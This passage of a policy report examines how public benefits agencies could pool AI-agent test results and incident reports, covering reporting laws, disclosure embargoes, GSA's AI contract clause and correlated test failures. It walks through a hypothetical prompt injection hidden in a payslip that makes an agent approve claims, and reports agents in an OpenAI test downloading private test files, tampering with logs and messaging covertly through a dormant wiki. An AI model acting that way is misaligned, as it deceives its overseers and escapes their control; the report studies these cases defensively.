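The duty may not cover unreleased models either. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal testing might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would decide case by case.

The United States has no federal requirement to report incidents involving a developer's internal models, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien). California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, but a state official said in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". Three of the law's four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially increased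 risk of catastrophe. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident.

They object that a developer may have to investigate to find out whether deception occurred, although a report is supposed to prompt that investigation. The Hugging Face case supports this objection. METR published its evidence of log tampering on August 26, more than a month after OpenAI discovered the incident and well past a 15-day deadline. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that California's governor has since ordered officials to recommend a broader definition, and that OpenAI has also asked the state to strengthen the law.

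| Channel | Who reports | Deadline | What the report contains | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Nobody has to | None | Up to 29 items on the event, harm and system | Whoever the body using the framework chooses |
| EU, high-risk systems | The provider; users must also alert it and the authorities | Generally 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest disruptions | The system, the incident, its likely cause and the corrective action | National authorities, under confidentiality rules |
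| EU, most capable models | The model's developer | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice allows 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for most other serious harm | Dates, harm, chain of events, model, response and cause | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California | The frontier developer | 15 days | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | The emergency office and attorney general, who may pass it to the governor, legislature, federal government and appropriate state agencies |

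None of these channels is designed to warn the offices that use a product. California publishes only annual totals, and the reports it receives are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Counsel Stack. The EU can share reports with other governments under confidentiality agreements, but an AI regulator abroad may have no contact with a benefits office. Many faults in a benefits agent, such as overpaying one claimant, would also fall below the reporting thresholds because they cause no deaths or infrastructure failures. Benefits agencies therefore need their own channel for smaller incidents.

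### Embargoes, sharing labels and protected reports

Software security has a well-tested method for handling dangerous findings, called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately, and both keep it secret while the vendor prepares a fix. This embargo has a deadline so that the vendor cannot delay forever. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days, or seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Project Zero reports that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. The deadline may have helped, though vendors were also getting better at releasing updates.

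Withholding everything about an agent's flaw until the vendor has a fix would be a mistake, because an office can often protect itself sooner. The Housing Office, for example, can take away its agent's ability to approve payments within minutes. Agencies can share a protective step at once, such as removing an agent's command line, and keep the attack method secret.

Agencies also need a simple way to say how far a recipient may pass a warning on. Security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. RED limits a warning to the named recipients. AMBER+STRICT allows sharing within the recipient's organization with people who need the information, and AMBER extends this to its clients. GREEN allows sharing within a wider community, such as all benefits agencies, but not in public. CLEAR sets no limit. The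 labels rely on trust and do not override the law. A label that is too strict can keep a warning from someone who needs to act on it, for example if a security officer receives a RED alert and may not show it to the person who controls the agent's permissions.

Aviation also has a way to learn about mistakes that nobody else would notice. Pilots and air traffic controllers can report safety problems to NASA, which has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. The FAA started the program but handed it to NASA because pilots were unlikely to confess to the body that could suspend their licenses. NASA removes names before it shares a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

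Denmark's experience suggests that such protection can increase reporting. In 2001, it made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers, protected those who reported from punishment and kept the reports confidential. Its air traffic service received about 980 reports in the first year, up from about 15 the year before. Part of this increase came from reports of minor events that controllers had not previously been expected to record. Because Denmark introduced all three measures together, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

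A benefits agency could adopt the same combination. Suppose a caseworker signs a draft without reading it and later discovers that the agent ignored a medical report. If the caseworker expects punishment, other offices may never learn that the agent ignores such reports. The agency could promise not to discipline staff who promptly report an honest mistake, while still correcting the decision on the claim.

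### A hidden sentence in a payslip

Suppose a caseworker at the Housing Office notices that the agent has approved a claim without a required document. A technician finds that the claimant's payslip contains nearly invisible text telling the agent that the claim has already passed review. In a copy of the claims system, the agent approves 14 of 20 incomplete mock claims with this text in the payslip and none of 20 without it.

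That afternoon, the office requires a caseworker to approve every claim that includes an uploaded file. It then sends an AMBER+STRICT alert to the Pensions Office and the Disability Office, describing the risk and the protective step but leaving out the hidden text. The vendor's security team gets the text and the logs, marked RED.

The other offices need different limits because their agents have different permissions. The Pensions Office's agent cannot approve anything, so caseworkers only have to compare each draft with the claimant's documents. At the Disability Office, an attacker might make the agent ask claimants for medical reports they don't need to send, so the office stops automatic requests until it has run a test.

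The vendor has to warn its other customers, since the Housing Office does not know who they are, especially abroad. The vendor may be tempted to wait until it has a fix, but agencies can limit the delay by contract. GSA's new clause on AI, for example, includes a 72-hour notice requirement. A central buyer such as GSA could alert its own customers without waiting for the vendor.

On day 12, the vendor delivers a new version that reads only text a person could see. The Housing Office tests it with the original payslip and 60 variations, including other file types and small but visible print. All of these attacks fail. If attackers chose at random from similar variations, their success rate could still be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence. Real attackers look for the variation that works, as NIST's testers did, so their success rate may be higher. The office therefore installs the fix but keeps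 caseworker approval for claims with uploaded files while it continues testing.

It also searches the 4,100 claims the agent has already processed and finds two more with hidden text, one of which led to a wrong payment of $640. The table shows how the shared record changes between the first alert and the retest.

| Part of the record | First alert, day 1 | Update, day 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Agent approved an incomplete claim after reading hidden text in a payslip | Same attack found in two earlier claims |
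| Evidence | One real claim; 14 of 20 test runs with the text, none of 20 without it | None of 60 new variations worked after the fix |
| Configuration | Product and model version, document reader, permission to approve small claims | New version of the document reader; caseworker approval for uploaded files |
| Harm | Payment stopped; earlier claims not yet checked | One wrong payment of $640; 4,100 claims checked |
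| Cause | Unknown | Document reader passed invisible text to the model |
| What others should do | Require human approval for claims with uploads; check outgoing requests | Install the fix, retest and search past claims |
| Still unknown | Which file types work, and whether other products are affected | Whether a new kind of hidden instruction would work |
| Sharing | AMBER+STRICT; attack text held separately as RED | GREEN; public summary due on day 45 |
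| Contact | Housing Office's incident team | The same team |

The public summary describes the type of attack, the affected versions and the fix, but leaves out the exact text of the attack. If the vendor had not delivered a fix, the offices could have published the risk and their protective steps by day 90. A red-team finding would go through the same process. Even if a hired tester had discovered the attack, the office would still have to search past claims, because someone else might have found it earlier.

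### Whether vendors would stop reporting

Vendors may share less if each disclosure leads to an investigation. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general investigated and subpoenaed OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI continued to disclose incidents, but it is one company and was under intense public scrutiny, so its behavior is weak evidence of what a small vendor would do when its faults have not attracted attention.

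Voluntary reporting also has gaps when nobody faces a penalty for staying silent. OpenAI's agents spent two months using a dormant German wiki to exchange messages. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI's leaders knew weeks before the company said anything publicly, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The European Commission later confirmed that it had received a report but would not say when.

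It is probably best to require incident reports and protect those who file honest ones. The act legal article *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report under the EU's system is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests going further and exempting those who report incidents from sanctions, as aviation does. Even with this protection, the vendor of a benefits agent should still have to repair the agent and compensate claimants. Otherwise, a vendor could report a fault it had known about for months and leave the public to pay for it.

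### What the number of reports can mislead people about

The number of incident reports can rise because people report more, without systems becoming more dangerous. Reports in Danish aviation rose 65-fold in a year because people had started to report what they saw. Once reports are in one place, officials and journalists will be tempted to treat their number as a measure of danger.

An office that checks its agent's work more carefully can report more mistakes even if the agent is no worse. Suppose the Housing Office and the Pensions Office each use an agent to process 10,000 claims, and both agents make mistakes on 1% of them. The Housing Office has caseworkers recheck 1,000 claims and finds about ten mistakes. The Pensions Office rechecks 100 and finds about one. Anyone comparing the totals would think the Housing Office had the worse agent. If a minister then criticized the Housing Office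 for its ten reports, the office would have a reason to check less.

Each office should publish how many claims its AI agent processed, how many of those claims people rechecked, and how many mistakes they found. To estimate a failure rate, the office should recheck a random sample of claims and keep those results separate from incidents that staff or claimants noticed. Individual reports are useful even without a failure rate, because one confirmed case is enough to alert the other offices.

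### Keeping the store from becoming a target

A central store of benefits tests and unfixed flaws would attract attackers, possibly including both fraudsters and the agents under test. The agents in OpenAI's test targeted Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold material about their test, and they downloaded private test files.

The operator can also expose reports by mistake. In 2023, a wrong access setting on the Homeland Security Information Network, which the US government uses to share sensitive information with states, cities and companies, gave all of the network's users access to an intelligence section. Over about two months, people without permission opened 439 reports a total of 1,525 times, according to an internal memo that WIRED reported on in 2025. A more secure login would not have prevented this, because these people already had accounts.

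Agencies can reduce the damage from a break-in by putting less in the store. The store needs the record in the table above, but the attack text can stay with the office that found the attack and the vendor that has to fix the weakness. Testers at another office can request the text from the contact in the record. Claimants' names and documents should also stay out, since the other offices can act without them. Someone who broke into the store could still learn which products had unfixed weaknesses, so the operator should show each office only the open records for products it uses, log every access and keep agents under test off the network.

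## What do contracts and secrecy law allow, and how strong are vendors' objections?

An office needs the right to run a test and to pass on what it learns before it can put a test result or an incident report into a shared store. These rights depend mostly on its contract with the vendor, though secrecy law also protects some of the vendor's information. GSA's new AI contract clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, matters to many buyers because so many federal agencies purchase through GSA.

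### How GSA's clause changed in 2026

GSA released the first draft of its proposed clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on March 6. It covered almost any AI that a contractor supplied or used under the affected contracts. Companies objected to this scope and to a ban on foreign AI components, as Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). On June 17, GSA published a revised draft and asked for comments by August 3.

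GSA then issued the final clause as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that it can apply before completing formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause from late September and had to use it from October 19, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). They may also add it to existing contracts. The wording could change again in the formal rulemaking that will follow.

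The final clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature, and government data go into or come out of the model (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, 2026). It would cover the Housing Office's agent if the office were a federal agency buying through GSA.

The table compares the provisions that matter most for shared testing. Further details of the final version come from Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026).

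| Provision | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | The government may run automated tests on the deployed system at any time, and the vendor must supply the tools | The government keeps this right and need not announce its tests | The government keeps this right, and the vendor must make "best efforts" to supply the tools |
| Benchmarks | The government owns them and need not show them to the vendor | The government must reveal them only if it penalizes the vendor for biased AI | Unclear |
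| Vendor's confidential documents | The government may disclose them only where the law specifically requires it | The vendor supplies documents under confidentiality protections | The vendor still supplies documents on request; the limits on passing them on are unclear |
| Notice of trouble | 72 hours for a confirmed or suspected security incident | 72 hours for a security incident or any known breach of the clause | 72 hours for a material violation of the clause |
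| Notice of harmful changes | 7 days after the vendor identifies a loss of quality or safety | 7 days, with some flexibility in emergencies | 7 days |
| Costs of removing the product after termination for cause | Vendor pays reasonable costs, with no cap | Contracting officer sets a cap | Cap of 25% of the affected order |

Over the three versions, GSA relaxed several demands on vendors but kept its right to test and strengthened its power to suspend a product. Under the first two drafts, a suspension lasted until the vendor fixed the performance problem. The final clause lets the government suspend use at any time and omits this limit.

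### What the right to test covers

The clause lets an agency test the product as configured for its own users, not only the underlying model. The government may test for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", which could include whether the agent applies the right rent limit.

However, the right covers automated tests and may not extend to people who play tenants or to hired attackers who try new tricks by hand. Many AI vendors' standard terms also forbid trying to bypass a product's safeguards, which a red team has to do. The Housing Office should therefore ask for a separate right to test with people. It should also ask for a copy of the agent that it can connect to its mock database, since the clause provides for tests of the live system.

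When a vendor replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the new one at least 30 days before withdrawing the old one for a major version, and at least 15 days before for a minor one. As Zava points out, this time is of little use to a buyer without its own test suite. A shared suite would help, since the Pensions Office could run the common tasks while the Housing Office ran those on rent.

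Many vendors build on another company's model and can't control when that company retires it. The clause requires these vendors to tell the agency within five business days of hearing from the model's developer, and to make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. On September 30, for example, Anthropic told developers that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 61 days later. OpenAI had scheduled its Evals testing tools to shut down the same day. Agencies that pool tests should avoid building them on one vendor's tools, or they might have to rebuild the suite when they need it to test a new model.

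### Which results and documents an agency may pass on

The March draft treated evidence that the government produces through its own tests very differently from documents that the vendor supplies, such as a description of how the agent works.

Under that draft, the government owned its benchmarks, test data and methods, as well as everything the AI system produced for it. If the Pensions Office ran 1,000 mock claims, it would own the claims, the agent's decisions and most of the log. The draft allowed the government to give results to the vendor and did not ban giving them to anyone else.

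Companies wanted to narrow the government's ownership. At a listening session in July, some commenters asked GSA to exclude system-generated metadata and logs, according to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird. GSA's final clause excludes "technical system-level generated information" and the vendor's own background data. It is unclear how much of an agent's log this covers. An entry showing that the agent opened a tenant's file and changed a payment describes government work, so the government has a strong claim to it. The same log may also contain instructions the vendor wrote for all its customers, and the office should remove those before sharing the log.

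The March draft barred the government from disclosing a vendor's confidential documents "absent specific legal requirements". It defined "Government" as any entity entitled to buy through GSA under two federal statutes, which cover federal agencies and, for some purchases, states and cities. One could therefore argue that an agency may show a document to another eligible body because both belong to the "Government". A vendor could answer that it gave the document to one agency for one contract. The draft did not settle this, and it is unclear whether the final clause keeps the ban or the definition.

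The safest reading is therefore different for each recipient:

| Recipient | The agency's own test results | The vendor's confidential documents |
|---|---|---|
| Another federal agency | Probably yes, though there are limits while a purchase is under way | Get the vendor's consent, or a contract term that allows it |
| A US state | Probably yes, but the state's public-records law may apply to its copy | Get consent, even if the state can buy through GSA |
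| A foreign government | The March draft neither allowed nor banned it; export controls or classification may prevent it | Get consent, and a written promise to protect the documents |

An agency can avoid this uncertainty by adding two sentences to its contract. The first would let the agency give its own results and configuration records to any public body. The second would let it share the vendor's documents with specified types of public bodies that accept the same duty of confidentiality. Neither would conflict with the purpose of GSA's clause, which is mainly to protect the government's data.

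The agency may also have to give the vendor permission to use what it reports. The March and June drafts barred vendors from using feedback containing government data and confidential information to improve their products. If the Housing Office reports the payslip attack and attaches its mock claims, those claims are government data too under the March draft, so the vendor might need written approval before using them to fix the product for everyone. An office that wants the vendor to repair the fault and warn other customers should give that approval when it sends the report.

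### What US secrecy law protects

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets and some other confidential business information they learn through their work, unless the law authorizes the disclosure. The penalties are a fine, up to a year in prison and loss of the job. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that companies cannot sue under this Act but can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their information.

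The Act has no express exception for sharing with another agency, though an agency may have other legal authority to share. An official who is unsure has a strong reason to refuse, because the official bears the risk of sharing while another office gets the benefit. A clear contract term would help officials more than general encouragement to share.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) governs requests from the public. Its fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information "obtained from a person", which includes a company. For decades, many courts asked whether releasing such information would cause the company substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019).

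In that case, a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much money individual stores received through the food stamp program. The Court ruled that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is always necessary. A 2016 amendment also requires an agency to foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, but this can be easier to show than substantial competitive harm.

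After this decision, an agency should be careful about promising confidentiality. Suppose a vendor gives the Housing Office an internal report showing that its agent fails on 12% of scanned documents. If the vendor has always kept such reports private and the contract promises confidentiality, the office can probably withhold the figure from a journalist. A blanket promise like the one in GSA's March draft would strengthen the vendor's case for secrecy. An agency that wants to publish some of the vendor's figures should therefore say which ones before it receives them.

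The confidentiality claim is much weaker when the office has measured the 12% itself. In *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2010), a news organization sought details of emergency loans. A federal appeals court held that the exemption did not cover them, because the Federal Reserve had generated the details by making the loans and had not obtained them from the borrowers. This reasoning fits a test score well, although courts do not seem to have ruled on tests of AI agents. The office would still need to edit the vendor's technical secrets out of any report that included them alongside its scores before releasing it.

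FOIA could also require the offices to release the test itself. Calling a benchmark government property keeps it from the vendor but does not exempt it from disclosure. Before the offices promise each other to keep tasks secret, their lawyers should identify an exemption that applies.

Federal law also prohibits officials from disclosing bidders' proposals, or the government's evaluations and rankings of them, before the award. If the Housing Office tests three bidders, it generally can't share the scores widely until it has chosen one. It can share its test suite with another public buyer earlier, provided the bidders don't gain access to it.

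### European and British rules

The European Union's 2014 procurement directive also bars a public buyer from disclosing information that a bidder has designated as confidential, unless the directive or national law provides otherwise. But in a 2021 case about a Lithuanian waste contract, the EU's Court of Justice held that the buyer must check whether a bidder's claim of confidentiality is justified. If it is, the buyer may still have to give a losing bidder the essential content in neutral form.

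A similar method would suit tests of agents. A Dutch benefits office could tell a Belgian one that a vendor's agent needs a second approval for payments above €500, without passing on the vendor's diagram of its payment controls. The Belgian office would learn what it needs to configure its own agent. The directive's rule on information from bidders would seldom apply to results that the Dutch office measured itself, but national law and the contract might.

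In the United Kingdom, neither the Procurement Act 2023 nor freedom-of-information law gives vendors an automatic veto over disclosure. The Act lets a public body withhold sensitive commercial information from the notices it must publish only if there is an overriding public interest in withholding it. Freedom-of-information law requires a body to weigh the public interest before withholding trade secrets or information whose release could harm a company's business.

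The 2023 Act also requires most public bodies to publish some facts about how suppliers perform. For most contracts worth more than £5 million, the buyer must set at least three performance indicators and publish ratings at least once a year. A British housing office could choose correct decisions on incomplete claims as one of these indicators. The rating would be too coarse to replace a test result, but other offices and claimants would see it, and the vendor would know this before signing.

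### Licenses that forbid publishing test results

Some software licenses forbid customers to publish benchmark results without the vendor's permission. Such terms are often called DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a University of Wisconsin computer scientist. In the early 1980s, DeWitt and colleagues compared the speed of several database systems, and Oracle's did badly. Oracle later added a ban on publishing such results to its license, and other database companies did the same.

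The bans have a reasonable defense, since an incompetent tester can make a good product look slow by choosing poor settings. But the bans also let a vendor approve favorable results and suppress the rest. Buyers then see a biased selection, even if every published figure is accurate.

Courts have not settled whether these bans are generally valid. In 2003, a New York court stopped Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, from using a term that restricted customers from publishing test results and reviews. The court objected to the term's misleading wording, so the ruling does not make every ban invalid. Amazon's cloud business has used a milder term, which allows customers to publish benchmark results if they include everything others need to repeat the test. An agency could easily accept this condition because its configuration record would contain most of that information.

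GSA's final clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including those that a user accepts by clicking a button, according to Wiley. It should therefore override a license that forbids the government to run its benchmarks, but it is less certain to override one that allows testing and forbids the agency to share the scores. A vendor could argue that there is no conflict, because the clause grants a right to test and the license only governs what happens to the results. The agency could reply that it owns the data and that the clause does not limit the data's use in this way. A contract that expressly allows sharing would avoid the dispute.

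Agencies that don't buy through GSA need to read the license even more carefully. A city might accept a benchmark ban along with the vendor's standard terms, test the agent, and learn only afterward that it can't warn other cities about problems it finds. Cities could use the standard forms they already share through the GovAI Coalition to ask vendors to remove such bans.

### Trade secrets and exposed weaknesses

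The companies that commented on GSA's drafts were responding to a purchasing clause, not a plan for pooling tests, so their arguments only partly apply to pooling. The most detailed comments come from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the US government. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition argues that the government could end up owning material derived from its members' existing intellectual property, and that GSA's demands for technical information about stored data could expose trade secrets.

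Vendors have good reason to protect their designs, training data and hidden instructions, because a competitor could use them and the Housing Office rarely needs to pass them on. GSA accepted part of this argument. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) mentions a trade-secret exception to the duty to supply documents, and the final clause gives more protection to work that a vendor developed independently of the contract.

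A failure rate is different because it describes what the product does, which any customer can observe, rather than how the vendor built it. Logs fall in between, because a rival with thousands of the agent's full responses could train its own system to imitate them. That gives agencies a reason to restrict large collections of logs, but not to hide the conclusion they drew from them.

The Coalition also wants "agents, skills, agentic harnesses" and evaluation methods excluded from the custom work the government owns. The Coalition is right that a vendor should keep ownership of a scaffold it built for all its customers. But the configuration record only has to identify the scaffold's version and settings, not include the vendor's code.

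Security is a more persuasive reason for delay, because even a table of failure rates can help fraudsters. If the Housing Office reports that its agent wrongly approves 12% of claims with blurred payslips and 1% of the others, fraudsters will know to upload blurred payslips. Other agencies need that breakdown to protect themselves, so the office should send it to them first and give the public an overall rate. Once the vendor has fixed the problem, or an embargo like those in software security has ended, the office can publish the breakdown.

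### Results out of context, and later tenders

The Coalition points out that no available language model can guarantee truthful answers. A single wrong answer therefore doesn't show that a vendor was careless or that its product is worse than a rival's. The Coalition also notes that a company adapting another developer's model may be blamed for faults it didn't cause and can't correct.

These are the vendors' best arguments about the quality of the evidence. Gringras's study and the Singapore–Korea exercise showed that scores also depend on the test set-up, so a reader who sees only "failed the government's test" could easily draw the wrong conclusion. But context can prevent this mistake, so the vendors' point supports fuller publication. The office should publish the configuration record and a margin of error and, if it knows, say whether the failure came from the model, the vendor's additions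 or the office's own database.

Vague standards make the problem worse. GSA's final clause reserves the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that the term could mean very different things to different people (Will, *'Hallelujah'*, 2026). It could be misused politically, and two agencies could give the same answer opposite scores. Before they pool a result, agencies should publish a definition that a second scorer can apply.

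A poor result may also count against a vendor in later tenders. Suppose Agent A failed on 5% of claims at the Pensions Office, and nobody has tested Agent B. If the Housing Office deducts points from A for those failures, it puts A's vendor at a disadvantage for having been tested, even though B might fail on 10%. Vendors would then have a reason to avoid the agencies that test most carefully.

The old result can improve the comparison without deciding it in advance if the Housing Office uses it to choose what to test, then gives both bidders the same tasks. For example, if A had trouble with missing payslips, the office might include 100 such claims in every bidder's test. It should also check whether A's vendor has changed the agent since the earlier result.

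Existing law gives vendors some protection. In 1980, a US appeals court ruled for Old Dominion Dairy, a supplier that had lost military contracts after officials questioned its integrity without giving it a chance to respond. Failing a software test is much less serious than being accused of dishonesty, but the vendor still deserves to be told. In the EU, buyers may exclude a company for serious or persistent failures under an earlier public contract, but only if those failures led to early termination, damages or a comparable sanction, so a poor score from another agency would not be enough.

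### Liability, missing information and duplicate demands

In June, the clause left the limit on vendors' liability blank for the contracting officer to fill in later. The Coalition's members reasonably objected that a company cannot price an unknown risk. The final clause limits what a vendor owes for removing a product after termination for cause to 25% of the affected order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order.

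Pooling could still raise the total, because one result might lead several agencies to end their contracts. If five agencies with orders of that size all terminated for cause, the limit would be $2.5 million. A result from another agency's configuration should therefore prompt an agency to check its own agent, but should not count as a breach by itself. The agency should also give the vendor time to fix any fault it confirms. Vendors would then mainly be liable for faults in what they had delivered to each agency.

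Companies also object that they cannot hand over information they don't have. The Coalition says most contractors adapt or use another company's model and so cannot see its training data or inner workings. GSA responded by requiring "best efforts" when a contractor vets its AI subcontractors, and by extending the clause only to subcontractors that handle government data. PSC (2026), a council of government contractors, had objected that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, could not meet some of the demands. Will reports that the final clause exempts fully open models and open-source components from the foreign-control requirements, but not models whose developers publish only the weights.

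This objection is sound for the developer's documents but weak against tests. The Housing Office doesn't need to know how the model was trained to find out whether an agent reveals a fraud flag. The Coalition proposes that GSA negotiate terms directly with the leading model developers and give contractors a list of approved ones. This would also help agencies pool evidence, because GSA could negotiate permission for every agency to share test results, which a small vendor could never obtain from its supplier.

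The complaint about duplicate demands partly supports pooling. The Coalition says a single security incident may require separate reports under rules for defense contractors, FedRAMP, CISA and individual agencies, with different deadlines, and it asks for one common trigger. The June draft already gave FedRAMP's incident procedures priority where they conflicted with the contract, but it left the other duties in place. A shared incident record would reduce the work if agencies accepted it in place of their own forms, but the vendors' complaint would be justified if agencies required both.

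Agencies should also accept the Coalition's request for a separate definition of AI incidents. The drafts borrowed their definition from federal cybersecurity law, which mainly concerns threats to information and computer systems. If an agent applied last year's rent limit to 300 tenants, the error might not meet that definition, though other housing offices would need to know about it. A definition for benefits agents could include wrong decisions above a certain number or value, private information sent to the wrong person, and actions the agent had no permission to take.

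Some companies warn that strict terms will drive vendors away. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, said parts of the rule's final version "could hamper technology companies from participating" in government sales. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) also lists Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies with major objections, notably to the "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. GSA has since dropped most of the language on those principles.

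The clause has been mandatory for less than two months, so it is too early to know whether vendors will leave. The large developers can afford to comply, so agencies should watch for a fall in bids from small companies. Shared results might help those companies if one good test that they can show to several agencies replaces separate demonstrations.

### A graded scheme of disclosure

Agencies don't have to choose between publishing everything and keeping everything secret. They could use four levels, with more detail for those who need it:

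| Who receives it | What they receive | The vendor's part |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Product and version, date, type of work, overall failure rate with its margin of error, and known limits | May comment first; the office publishes the comment with the result |
| Public bodies that use the product or plan to buy it | Configuration record, failure rates by type of case, and protective steps | May comment first, except on urgent warnings |
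| Named testers at those bodies | Test tasks and logs, without claimants' data or the vendor's hidden instructions | Learns which bodies have the logs |
| The office that received them | The vendor's confidential documents | Must agree before the office passes them on, unless the contract or the law already allows it |

The third level should also exclude suppliers' staff who work inside a public body, unless they promise not to use the material for a competing product. Otherwise, a company that runs the Pensions Office's computers could see a rival's logs. Foreign governments could join the second or third level under an agreement that covers their own public-records laws and specifies who may see the material.

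Vendors should have a short, fixed time to check a result before the office releases it. US rules on contractor performance reviews have long allowed 14 days for comments before other buyers see a review, and the same period seems reasonable here. The office would send the vendor the draft result, the configuration record and a few of the failed cases. It would then retire those cases from the secret part of the suite, since the vendor could train its agent on them. The office would send urgent warnings to other offices immediately and forward the vendor's comments later.

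The right to correct mistakes needs some care, because vendors have little reason to point out errors in their favor. Suppose the Housing Office runs 150 mock claims and counts nine failures, or 6%. The vendor shows that four of the nine were correct answers, marked wrong because the scoring program used last year's rent limit for one district. If the office changed only those four results, the failure rate would fall to 3.3%.

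But the same mistake affected 20 claims. When the office rescores all 20, it finds three more failures, in which the agent also used last year's limit and the program wrongly marked its answer correct. The true count is therefore eight failures, or 5.3%. The vendor was right about the scoring error, but correcting only the cases it raised would have made the agent look much better than it was. An office that accepts a correction should apply it to every result the same error could have affected.

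If the office and the vendor still disagree, someone from another office should review the evidence, perhaps within ten more days. The reviewer could order a correction or a new test, but the vendor could not block publication just by refusing to agree. The office would publish the result with the vendor's objection beside it. If the vendor released an improved agent in the meantime, the office would add a new result and keep the old one under its version number, because other offices might still be running the old version.

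## What could go wrong with a common suite, and who should run it?

Even if every vendor agreed to let agencies share test results, a common suite could make the agencies worse at finding faults. Agencies that all run the same tests miss the same problems, and vendors need to prepare for only one suite. Someone also has to pay for the suite, decide what counts as a failure, and resist pressure to change that standard.

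### Faults that every tester misses

Suppose a typical test has a 30% chance of missing a serious fault in an agent. If five offices each write their own test and their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss the fault is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If they all use one shared test, the chance is 30%.

Five separate tests would do worse than 0.24% in practice, because testers read the same guidance, imagine the same typical claimant and often use the same AI model as a judge. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, adapt a formula that engineers use for backup systems that fail together. Let c be the probability that a shared cause makes every test miss the fault, and q the probability that a single test misses it for reasons of its own when there is no shared cause. The probability that all k tests miss it is then

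c + (1 − c)qᵏ

The table applies this to five tests that each miss the fault 30% of the time. The shares in the first column are illustrative.

| Share of each test's misses that have a shared cause | Chance that all five tests miss the fault |
|---|---|
| None | 0.24% |
| One tenth | 3.2% |
| Half | 15% |
| All | 30% |

More tests reduce only the second term, so if half the misses have a shared cause, even a hundred tests would leave a 15% chance of missing the fault.

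People who work separately tend to make the same mistakes. In a software experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander recount, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written independently to one specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are hard for everyone, and this is probably true of benefits tests too, where a hard case might be a tenant who has two part-time jobs and moved in the middle of the month.

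Reviewers can share blind spots too. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently check each task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently. The audit found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). At least 16% of the whole set had therefore passed three reviews despite serious faults, although the later reviewers may have applied a stricter standard.

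AI judges are no more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so buying a judge from another vendor helps less than an office might hope.

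Researchers estimate that a panel of n judges is equivalent to n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent judges, where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent judges, and that the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data for online shops, ρ was 0.36, so 21 judge set-ups were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. That panel outperformed every individual judge, and adding a new model family helped more than adding a new prompt. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of AI judge shared errors.

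*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that how much of this agreement is excessive depends on what it is compared with. Many models will get a hard question wrong without having copied anything from each other. The Housing Office misses the fault either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. Using a different judge can fix a blind spot that comes from a shared model, while a hard case may need a caseworker.

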